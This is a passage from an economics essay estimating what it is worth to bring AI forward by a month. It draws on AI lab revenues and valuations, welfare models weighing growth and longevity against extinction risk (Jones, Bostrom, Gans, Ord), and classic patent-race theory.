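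If $50 billion was 20 percent less than OpenAI expected, it expected about $62 billion, and the shortfall was roughly $1 billion a month. That figure probably overstates what OpenAI lost by having a less attractive model than its rivals. Sales targets can be too optimistic, and growth was already slowing before GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November. Prices for leading American models had also fallen by almost a quarter in about a month during the summer, as cheaper Chinese models gained customers.

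### A month of revenue and a month of consumer surplus

The shift formula works for revenue as well as consumer surplus, given the yearly rate at two dates. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes press reports that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127 percent from a year earlier. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by four gives yearly rates of about $68 billion and $5.5 billion. OpenAI is still private, so only leaked figures are available. Its annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports*.

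| | Rate at start | Rate at end | Value of one month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's revenue, worldwide (third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026) | $5.5 billion | $67.8 billion | $5.2 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue, worldwide (end of 2025 to end of November 2026) | $21.4 billion | $50 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Consumer surplus from all AI tools, US (July 2025 to July 2026) | $116 billion | $183 billion | $5.6 billion |

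If Anthropic's revenue had run a month ahead for a year, the company would have gained almost as much as all American users would have if everything about AI had come a month earlier. In the summer of 2026, American users' surplus from AI tools, meaning the value they got beyond what they paid, was about $15 billion a month, while Anthropic took in about $5.6 billion a month worldwide. The gains from a month's lead are close despite that gap because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, rising twelvefold in a year while the surplus grew by 58 percent.

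Like the yearly totals, these one-month values don't give a capture share, partly because revenue isn't profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports another operating loss after that. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in a single quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). An extra month of sales could still be quite profitable, because these losses include research on future models, which costs the same whether or not the current model sells sooner. The cost of hurrying would have to be subtracted from that profit.

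The revenue is also worldwide, while the surplus covers only the United States and leaves out gains to business customers, with whom Anthropic does especially well. Some of Anthropic's growth may be business taken from OpenAI. As with the surplus, finishing one model early would not bring all of this growth forward. The estimate also depends heavily on timing. By the same formula, a month's advance was worth nothing to OpenAI during the two months when its revenue did not grow.

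### What investors are paying for

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that being ahead in AI brings only marginal and temporary benefits. They write that the competition has no finish line, and that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too because knowledge leaks so easily. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release alone showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its own reasoning model four months later. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

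Arbel and Tokson add that a chatbot, unlike a social network, doesn't become much more useful because other people use it, so customers are free to leave. They mainly dispute the idea of a race between the United States and China, and grant that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether individual companies can build lasting advantages. The quick turnover on OpenRouter and the similar scores of closed laboratories fit their view well.

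Investors appear to expect larger profits. In August 2025, Smith pointed out in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion, and took this as a sign that markets expected competition to hold down their profits. In November 2026, according to Landymore, Anthropic alone raised $81 billion by selling shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Forlini reports that the shares were 45 percent above the offer price on 4 December, which puts the company's value at around $2.2 trillion.

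Smith says the average American company trades at about 30 times its yearly earnings. At that ratio, a company worth $2.2 trillion would earn $73 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's entire revenue at its third-quarter rate, so its shareholders are counting on profits it does not yet make.

Investors could accept a valuation like this whether they expect one winner or several laboratories sharing an enormous market. They could also be wrong, as Nordhaus's figures suggest investors were about computer and software companies in the late 1990s. Still, investors distinguish between laboratories. Forlini reports that within weeks of Anthropic's offering, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. OpenAI's larger losses may explain this just as well as its weaker model does.

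The share price also gives a rough value for a month, if the whole future moves. Let $V$ be the company's market value, $r$ the yearly return that investors require, and $\pi_0$ its current yearly profit. If every future profit came a short time $d$ earlier, the company's value would rise by about

$$d\,(rV-\pi_0)$$

This is the shift formula with discounting, applied to the company's entire future. Investors receive all later profits slightly sooner but lose the current profit skipped at the start. With $V$ at $2.2 trillion, $r$ at 10 percent and current profit near zero, moving that future forward by a month is worth about $18 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. Some of that gain could come from competitors' future profits, and investors have no reason to price in harms to other people.

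If rivals catch up and later profits are unchanged, the laboratory gains only what it earns from one more month in the lead. Based on OpenAI's shortfall, that might be $1 billion in revenue, and less in profit. The two views of the market therefore differ mainly over whether a month gained now still raises profits years later.

The record so far suggests that a lead mostly doesn't last, but investors may be betting on a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves itself, and notes the company's warning to investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If leads compound once AI does AI research, lags from 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to later ones. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would give anyone a durable advantage, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But the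 decades-long leads they cite, in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, rest on industrial capacity and enormous investment. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which a competitor can't reproduce by training on a chatbot's answers.

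## Welfare models of when transformative AI should arrive

Economists often judge a policy by asking what an imagined planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses would choose. A planner who could set the arrival date of transformative AI would have no rivals to worry about, so the planner's choice is a benchmark for the social return to having it arrive a month sooner, not a forecast of what laboratories will do. Published benchmarks differ widely. In one model the planner refuses a 5 percent risk of human extinction, while in another the planner accepts a risk of almost 97 percent. A few assumptions account for most of this gap.

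### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, has two models of this choice. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) In the simpler one, consumption per person grows by 10 percent for each year that people use advanced AI, but each year of use also carries a small chance δ of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to use it. Another year is worth having as long as

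$$g \ge \delta\, v(c)$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a person, so $v$ is roughly 6 today.

Running the AI for a month permanently raises everyone's consumption by about 0.8 percent. If δ, the annual extinction risk, is 1 percent, that month also adds a 1-in-1,200 chance of extinction, which is as bad as losing 0.5 percent of consumption. If δ is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 1 percent, which exceeds the gain, so the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones calls these two values of δ "completely made up", but both are well within the range that experts debate.

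People value a year of life more as they get richer, so $v$ rises with consumption, and the planner stops the AI when $v$ reaches $g/\delta$, which is 10 in the safer case. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and $v$ reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. The planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being has an upper limit. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

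In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, on the day people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a year's well-being is $7 - 1/c$, so it is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Jones adds up all future years at a discount rate of 1 percent, net of births. Total welfare is then

$$W = \frac{7}{0.01+m} - \frac{1}{0.01+m+g}$$

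where $m$ is the death rate. The planner adopts the AI if the risk is lower than the share of $W$ that people would lose by going without it.

| | Growth | Death rate | Welfare | Acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | |
| Faster growth | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | no limit | 1% | 350 | 7.1% |
| Longer lives only | 2% | 0.5% | 438 | 26% |
| Faster growth and longer lives | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29% |

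(Jones does not report the case of longer lives only, but it follows from the same formula.)

Infinite consumption would justify only slightly more risk than 10 percent growth, because well-being is already at six sevenths of its maximum. The benefit of longer life has no such limit, and the planner can compare it directly with the risk by weighing deaths prevented against deaths caused. The acceptable risk therefore depends far more on whether AI would cure diseases than on how rich it would make people, unless γ is close to 1. At a γ of 1.01, faster growth alone justifies a 35 percent risk.

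In Jones's model, giving more weight to the distant future can make a planner more or less cautious, depending on whether medical advances lengthen lives. When he lowers the discount rate, the risk worth accepting in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves, because all later generations live longer too. Part of this rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, so that longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

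The averages also don't show the conflict between rich and poor. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a $v$ of 2.5 and would gain from another year of AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average has a $v$ of 13 and would lose at any yearly risk above about 0.8 percent.

### Whether speed shortens the danger

Jones's models have no way to make the AI safer. In an earlier paper he describes, Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), risk rises with total consumption but falls with spending on protection. Humanity may then be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), summarizes the 2020 paper as concluding that faster growth can shorten the dangerous phase and raise the chance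 of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the near term. Trammell and Aschenbrenner returned to the argument in a 2024 paper of the same name as the 2020 one.

Whether faster technological progress lowers the total risk of extinction depends on how the risk arises. Suppose humanity must pass through ten dangerous stages of technology, and each year spent in a stage carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The total risk is 9.6 percent at one stage a year and 4.9 percent at two. But if the 1 percent chance comes from entering each stage, for example because someone has to run an untested system, the total is 9.6 percent at either speed. If protection also improves only with time, going faster means entering each stage less prepared, which raises the total.

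The extra spending on protection also depends on γ. Richer people spend more on safety because extra consumption is worth less to them. If that value fell slowly as people got richer, growth would do less to end the dangerous phase. Jones and Aschenbrenner therefore agree on why wealth makes people cautious, but differ on whether a richer society can spend money to lower the risk.

### Learning about harm by waiting or by using

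Jones's planner knows how large the risk is, but a real government would have to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a planner who learns whether a technology is harmful simply as time passes. If the damage is hard to undo, this planner should hold back and adopt gradually as the evidence comes in. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on that way of learning. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, who modeled the takeoff period.)

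Gans's model has two periods. Using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit $b$. With probability μ the AI is harmful, in which case using it everywhere does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. If the AI is harmful, people may discover this in the first period, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If a fifth of possible uses go ahead, the chance of discovery is one in five.

Take a benefit of 1 and a damage of 3, and count the second period at nine tenths of the first. Without any learning, adoption pays if the chance of harm is below one in three. Now suppose it is 36 percent. Using AI everywhere in the first period loses 0.08 on average (1 minus 36 percent of 3). But it also settles the question. In the 64 percent of cases where no harm appears, people can safely use AI in the second period and gain 1, which is worth 0.58 today on average. The planner should therefore adopt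 it everywhere at once, despite expecting a loss at first, provided that people can stop if it goes wrong. With these numbers, this holds at any chance of harm up to 49 percent. (The manuscript's general formula for this limit has a minus sign where the proof requires a plus.)

The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period under each assumption. In the rows on waiting, a harmful AI has a 50 percent chance of being exposed by the second period even if nobody uses it.

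| How the planner learns | 30% chance of harm | 36% chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting, if adoption is reversible | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting, if adoption is irreversible | 0% | 0% |
| By using, if adoption is reversible | 100% | 100% |
| By using, if adoption is irreversible | 59% | 44% |

When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner becomes more cautious under either kind of learning, as in Acemoglu and Lensman. A pessimistic planner who can learn only from use chooses a partial rollout instead of no rollout.

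The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Gans writes mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and points out that laboratory tests miss how people change their behavior once a product is widely used. A chatbot that seems harmless in a trial may still discourage students when every classmate has it. For harms like these, earlier release brings knowledge sooner. But nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a dangerous model may show no warning signs at small scale. Gans's argument supports releasing ordinary products early but has little bearing on the most dangerous steps of the takeoff period.

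*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that decides how many people may use a new algorithm in the first period. A small release serves as a test, after which the developer either releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. Unlike the planner, the developer counts harm to itself but not to others, and it expects less harm than the public does. Both differences push it toward releasing the algorithm to too many people too soon.

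Charging the developer for the damage it does could fix the first problem, but Guerreiro and colleagues show why this isn't enough if the developer is also too optimistic. Suppose each user would pay 10 dollars, and the public expects 15 dollars of damage per user while the developer expects 6. If the government promises to tax the damage that actually occurs, the developer expects to pay 6 dollars per user and releases the algorithm to everyone. A tax based on the damage the public expects can correct the final release, but it may make the developer run too large a test. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favor approval in two steps. A regulator first either approves the release or requires a test of a set size. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether the algorithm may be released to everyone.

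### Counting only people now alive

In Bostrom's model, the planner counts only people alive today and cares mostly about how long they live. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 5 million a month.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it kills everyone with probability $x$ and otherwise works, it raises life expectancy as long as

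$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97 percent. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy after a successful launch, and most of those years lie far in the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in the same choice between launching now and never launching falls to about 44 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 72 percent.

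A planner can usually delay a launch instead of choosing between now and never, so Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets the planner wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. The table gives the paper's results for the best delay if research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

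| | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting years of life | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterward | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less in a long life | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Very fast safety research shortens the best delay because the work is soon done. Without discounting, very slow research often shortens it too, because people would die waiting for little improvement. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but this is less secure when research is slow and people discount the future. With a starting risk of 50 percent, a 3 percent discount rate and research that cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the best delay is 29 years. If research cuts the risk by only 0.1 percent a year, the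 best delay is 142 years.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research probably advances unevenly. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after a laboratory has built the system, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and then slowly again.

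Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If the planner can't change the arrival date, the best plan is to wait the five years, pause for another nine months, and launch with a risk of about 9 percent. If the planner can speed up the first stage as much as it likes, it should skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would then launch four and a half years sooner, with a risk of about 10 percent.

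The advice to hurry and then pause depends on a burst of progress in lowering the risk once the system exists. If research continued to lower the risk by only 5 percent a year at that point, hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years would leave the risk at almost 19 percent. Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

It also requires someone to be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since that needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But a 1.3-year pause is much longer than the current leads between closed laboratories, which are only weeks. A pause longer than the lead takes an agreement or a government order, and Bostrom lists many ways for those to go wrong. Work might move to military programs or less careful countries, computing power might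 pile up and make later progress more abrupt, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know the risk but can run safety tests as research advances. A system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. The planner launches soon if the results are good and waits if they are bad, so the launch date isn't fixed in advance. This is Acemoglu and Lensman's learning by waiting, except that the most informative tests can't be run until the system exists. The value of learning is therefore a reason to build the system quickly and then delay its launch. However, the tests in the model can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

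### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's model gives no weight to future people. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work centered the case for reducing extinction risk on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Leaving them out greatly shortens the recommended wait. Waiting is dangerous for people now alive because 2.5 percent of them die each year, but it endangers humanity as a whole only to the extent that something else might cause extinction first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year and that a successful launch removes it. With an AI risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, a planner who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 29 years, while Bostrom's planner waits eight months.

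A note at the top of the online version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the best date all things considered depends on factors the paper leaves out. Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a better one. He also thinks that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Haggstrom objects that such disclaimers let Bostrom disown a reckless policy after making the case for it.

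Haggstrom also doubts that living people want what the model says is good for them. Most people would probably think it mad to ask what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. Many of them also care about what happens after they die. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 percent to about 6. Even weak concern for future generations can therefore change the answer a great deal. Bostrom considers people's concern for their living relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

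A patient can refuse surgery, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they consented. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and complains that Bostrom's paper does not address consent. Bostrom does not seem to have answered this objection, and his results make it more pressing because they show how much people's interests differ. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, his formula implies that an immediate launch is best for a person with ten years left to live at any risk below 48 percent. For a person with 60 years left, the limit is 13 percent. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would probably make the best date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from launching soon. The young would then bear a risk that is against their own interest.

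Another problem with the averages is that they don't distinguish a chance that everyone dies from the certain death of the same share of people. A footnote in the paper allows the risk to be read as that share. On that reading, the calculation would justify killing 96 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 4 percent could live for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats the death of a tenth of the population like a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and says many people feel the two are different.

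Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years and the limit on acceptable risk would be 77 percent, but nine people in ten would face that risk for no gain in lifespan. Bostrom leaves questions about how countries and individuals would share the benefits for other work.

### When the end moves too

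Ord's essay for Forethought considers all of humanity's future and finds that speeding up progress becomes a loss if progress itself causes humanity's end. An example using whole years shows how sure one would have to be of an outside cause to expect a gain.

Suppose humanity has five years left, with benefits of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, for a total of 600, and that a sixth year would have brought 150. Now suppose faster progress brings these benefits forward by a year, so that people skip the year worth 100. If humanity ends on a fixed date, they get the year worth 150 instead, and the total rises to 650, a gain of 50, as the shift formula implies. If progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year earlier and nothing replaces the skipped year, so the total falls to 500, a loss of 100.

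Faster progress might bring forward nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy. Advancing progress by a year always gives up a year worth 100, but it adds a sixth year worth 150 only if the end date is fixed. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fixed end date is above two in three. If the sixth year were worth 1,500 because transformative AI had arrived, any chance above one in fifteen would be enough.

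Ord suggests that economists have mostly overlooked the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever. In those models, each year can gain by getting the next year's progress early, and there is no final year to bear the loss. Discounting also obscures the problem by giving little weight to the people alive at the end. Ord adds that progress could lengthen the future by protecting humanity from natural disasters, but he thinks this can't save the general argument for faster progress, since natural disasters pose little risk of extinction and progress seems to have created larger risks.

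This doesn't make progress bad overall, and Ord says he isn't arguing that it is. The calculation applies only when everything advances together. Advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others can change when humanity ends, or whether it ends early. Speeding up AI capabilities by a month without doing the same for safety is uneven in this way, and the resulting loss can be far greater than the loss of one early year.

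### The value of a month close to transformative AI

In Bostrom's first timing model, without discounting, suppose superintelligence is ready to launch and safety research would keep cutting the risk by 10 percent a year if people waited.

If the risk is 1 percent, launching a month sooner adds about 2.7 years to the average person's life expectancy. About one person in 480 would have died during that month and missed the chance of another 1,400 years, while the lost month of research hardly matters. If the risk is 50 percent, a month of research would have lowered it by 0.44 percentage points, adding a little over 6 years of life expectancy. Avoiding that month's deaths adds only 1.4 years, because the survivors have just an even chance of getting the long life. Launching a month sooner therefore lowers the average person's life expectancy by about 4.8 years. It starts to lower life expectancy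 at a risk of about 19 percent.

If safety research also moves a month ahead, so that the risk at launch stays at 50 percent, launching a month earlier adds 1.4 years instead of subtracting 4.8. Laboratories might come near this case if they share safety findings and use AI to work through them faster. A laboratory that launches a month earlier by cutting its safety work causes the 4.8-year loss or a larger one.

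Discounting by 3 percent a year makes the amounts much smaller. Launching a month sooner then adds about three weeks of life at a risk of 1 percent and takes away about eight weeks at 50 percent, with the gain turning into a loss at 15 percent. Even so, at Jones's $250,000 for a year of life, three weeks for every American is worth around $5 trillion, and eight weeks around $13 trillion. By comparison, under the shift formula, having all of today's AI tools a month earlier was worth $5.6 billion to American users over the year to July 2026.

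These sums are very rough and depend on a huge gain in lifespan that may never come. If AI only made people richer, Jones's ceiling on well-being would keep the gain from getting it a month sooner small, but the loss from an added risk of extinction would stay the same. The sums also apply only to speeding up transformative AI itself. A laboratory that releases its next chatbot a month early, without affecting later progress, creates almost none of these gains or losses for the public.

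## Theory of races for a commercial prize

Laboratories, unlike a planner who picks the arrival date of AI, have rivals. Economists studied how rivalry affects the speed of research decades before anyone raced to build AI. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the predecessors of its model of AI developers, starting with three papers from 1979 and 1980 about firms competing to make the same invention. Even without any risk of catastrophe, firms in those early models may race too fast or too slowly for society's good, and a short formula distinguishes the two cases.

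### What a firm expects from a race

Suppose $N$ firms are trying to make the same invention. Each spends $x$ a year until one of them succeeds, and each succeeds at a rate $h$, which rises with spending. At a rate of 0.3 a year, a firm working alone would need 3.3 years on average. The first to succeed gets a prize $V$, the value on that day of all its later profits from the invention, and the others get nothing.

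While the race lasts, a firm gains $hV - x$ a year on average. The chance that nobody has won by time $t$ is $e^{-Nht}$, and the firm discounts the future at a rate $r$. Adding up over all future dates gives its expected payoff:

$$\int_0^\infty (hV-x)\,e^{-(r+Nh)t}\,dt=\frac{hV-x}{r+Nh}$$

This is the payoff in Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market Structure and Innovation*, apart from a fixed cost of entering. The paper revises a model from Loury (1979) in which firms pay for all their research at the start.

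Now let the invention be worth $W$ to society as a whole, so that $W - V$ goes to users and others outside the race. Suppose one firm speeds up a little and raises its success rate by a small amount ε. The race is now likely to end sooner, which affects two groups that the firm ignores. Its $N-1$ rivals have less time in which to win, and together they lose

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(N-1)(hV-x)}{(r+Nh)^2}$$

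People outside the race get their benefits sooner, and gain

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{r(W-V)}{(r+Nh)^2}$$

If the rivals lose more than outsiders gain, the firm wants more speed than is good for society. So at any common level of spending, firms want to go too fast exactly when

$$(N-1)(hV-x) > r(W-V)$$

The left side is business stealing. The right side is the value the winner does not capture, multiplied by the discount rate because outsiders gain only from getting the invention earlier than they otherwise would.

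Suppose three firms compete for a prize of $1 billion and the discount rate is 5 percent. Each firm spends $100 million a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year, so the first success comes after 13 months on average. Firms would choose this level of spending if 10 percent more of it raised the success rate by about 4 percent. The left side is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.4. The right side is 0.05 × (W − 1), which equals 0.4 when the total value, W, is $9 billion. The race is therefore too fast if the winner captures more than a ninth of the total value, and too slow if it captures less.

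### Applying the historical capture share

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is a share after research costs, whereas the prize $V$ also has to cover those costs. In the example, research uses up a third of the expected prize, so 2.2 percent after costs corresponds to a $V$ of about 3.3 percent of $W$, which is still far below 11 percent. At that share, outsiders gain almost four times as much from a little extra speed as the rivals lose, so the firms are much too slow.

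The answer changes if the invention is only weeks away. Suppose the same three firms each spend $1 billion a year and each succeed at a rate of 3 per year, so the first success comes after about six weeks on average. The left side is ten times as large, and the two sides balance at a $W$ of $81 billion, or a capture share of 1.2 percent. Every capture share in Nordhaus's range would then make the race too fast. A firm that improves its chance of winning by one percentage point takes about as much from its rivals as before, but it brings the invention forward by only a tenth as many days.

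That is closer to the situation of the leading closed laboratories, whose models come out within weeks of each other. But if a rival can match a new model within weeks, the winner's prize is only what it earns in those weeks and from any customers it keeps afterward. That might be well below 1.2 percent of what the model is worth to everyone. The capture share for a whole invention may not apply to a lead this short, so it doesn't follow that these laboratories are racing too fast.

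The simple model also gives losers nothing, but the second laboratory to build a good chatbot can still sell it. For such a race, $V$ should be the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second. $W$ should include the value of knowledge that leaks to other firms, minus any harms to the public. If those harms are large enough to make $W$ smaller than $V$, the right side becomes negative and even a firm without rivals moves too fast. These models have no term for a hazard that rises with speed and threatens everyone.

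### More rivals

In Loury's model, each firm spends less when more firms join the race. A firm pays its costs up front, and extra rivals lower its chance of getting the money back. The first success still comes sooner, because the firms together do more research. In Lee and Wilde's model, by contrast, each firm spends more per year when more firms join. A condition in Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis, shows why. A firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the prize minus what the firm expects from staying in the race, which it gives up by winning. With more rivals, staying in the race is worth less, so the firm gains more from winning now and spends more to speed up.

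The table shows this for a prize of 1, a discount rate of 5 percent, and a yearly cost of $h^2/2$ for a success rate of $h$. The last column gives the capture share above which the race is too fast.

| Firms | Each firm's yearly success rate | Average time to first success | Break-even capture share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.27 | 44 months | 100% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 9 months | 10% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 5 months | 4.9% |
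| 5 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 2.5% |

Adding the second firm makes by far the biggest difference. If the two firms had a single owner who cared only about profit, each would work at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.68. Vickers warns that Lee and Wilde's result does not imply that each firm spends more in total, since a race with more firms also ends sooner. In the table, each firm works faster in a race of three than in a race of two, but expects to spend 13 percent of the prize instead of 16 percent.

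Loury concludes that each firm spends more than is socially optimal and that too many firms enter. But he assumes that private and social value are equal ($W = V$), which makes the right side of the comparison zero, so any profitable race is too fast. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, find that competition in research may push innovation past the social optimum, and that firms may do their research too fast while taking too few risks. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, find instead that the market does too little research, however many firms there are. The theory gives no general presumption in either direction, so the answer depends on the numbers.

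### Falling behind

Vickers points out that these models are not really about races, because it doesn't matter who is ahead. A firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, so a laboratory that has worked on a problem for ten years is no closer to solving it than one that started this morning with the same budget. Reinganum let firms adjust their spending over time. But Vickers shows that if firms discount the prize in the same way as their costs, and the race has no distant deadline, they face the same race each day until someone wins. They therefore choose a constant effort, and the model reduces to a case of Lee and Wilde's.

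When past progress counts toward winning, a firm that is behind may give up. Vickers compares this to a race in which running hurts, and hurts more at higher speed. A runner who starts well behind and knows the leader would match any burst of speed has no reason to try, so the leader can jog to the finish. Harris and Vickers modeled two firms that take turns to move and can see each other's progress. Usually one firm has such an advantage that it behaves as if the other did not exist, except perhaps at the very start. A firm that values the prize more, is more patient or has lower research costs can deter even a rival that is closer to the finish.

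In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole studied when a small head start is enough to end a race. If progress is steady and everyone can see it, the leader can always respond in time, so even a slight lead may make the other firm quit. If progress comes in jumps, or a firm can't see what its rival is doing, it is worth staying in because the trailing firm might get ahead before the leader reacts.

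Vickers extended earlier work on races with several stages. In this model, effort raises the chance of finishing the next stage but doesn't guarantee it, and firms try hardest when they are level and near the end. In a variant where the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war, both firms slow down markedly once one has a lead, and the leader very probably wins.

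The leading closed laboratories are so close that these models would predict hard racing among them. The makers of open-weight models are harder to explain, because they trail by months and have not given up. One explanation is that second place in AI is still profitable. Another is that a follower can cheaply copy part of the leader's work.

### Who wants the next prize more

AI laboratories also compete to develop one model after another, so the result of one race affects the next. Vickers finds that whether the current leader or the laggard gains more from winning the next patent depends on how the two compete for customers.

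Suppose the leader makes a product for $50, the laggard makes it for $55, and a new patent would let its owner make it for $45. The two firms sell the same product, and at a price of $p$ dollars customers buy $100 - p$ units. If the firms compete only on price, the winner of the patent charges just under the loser's cost and takes the whole market. The leader would earn $450 if it won the patent, the laggard would earn $250 if it won, and the loser would earn nothing. The leader would therefore outbid the laggard each time and pull further ahead.

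Competition is softer if each firm decides how much to produce and lets the market set the price. Both firms then make a profit, whichever one wins the patent. The patent is worth about $264 to the laggard and $244 to the leader, so the laggard wins it and overtakes the leader. With a larger improvement or a wider gap in costs, the leader would again have more to gain from the patent.

The lead on OpenRouter changed more than once in 2025 while prices stayed mostly steady, which fits Vickers's case of softer competition. But the labs' models differ in quality as well as cost, and one year of lead changes is weak evidence.

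### Going first to avoid going second

A firm may also move early just to keep a rival from doing so. Fudenberg and Tirole analyzed this in 1985 for firms that can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time.

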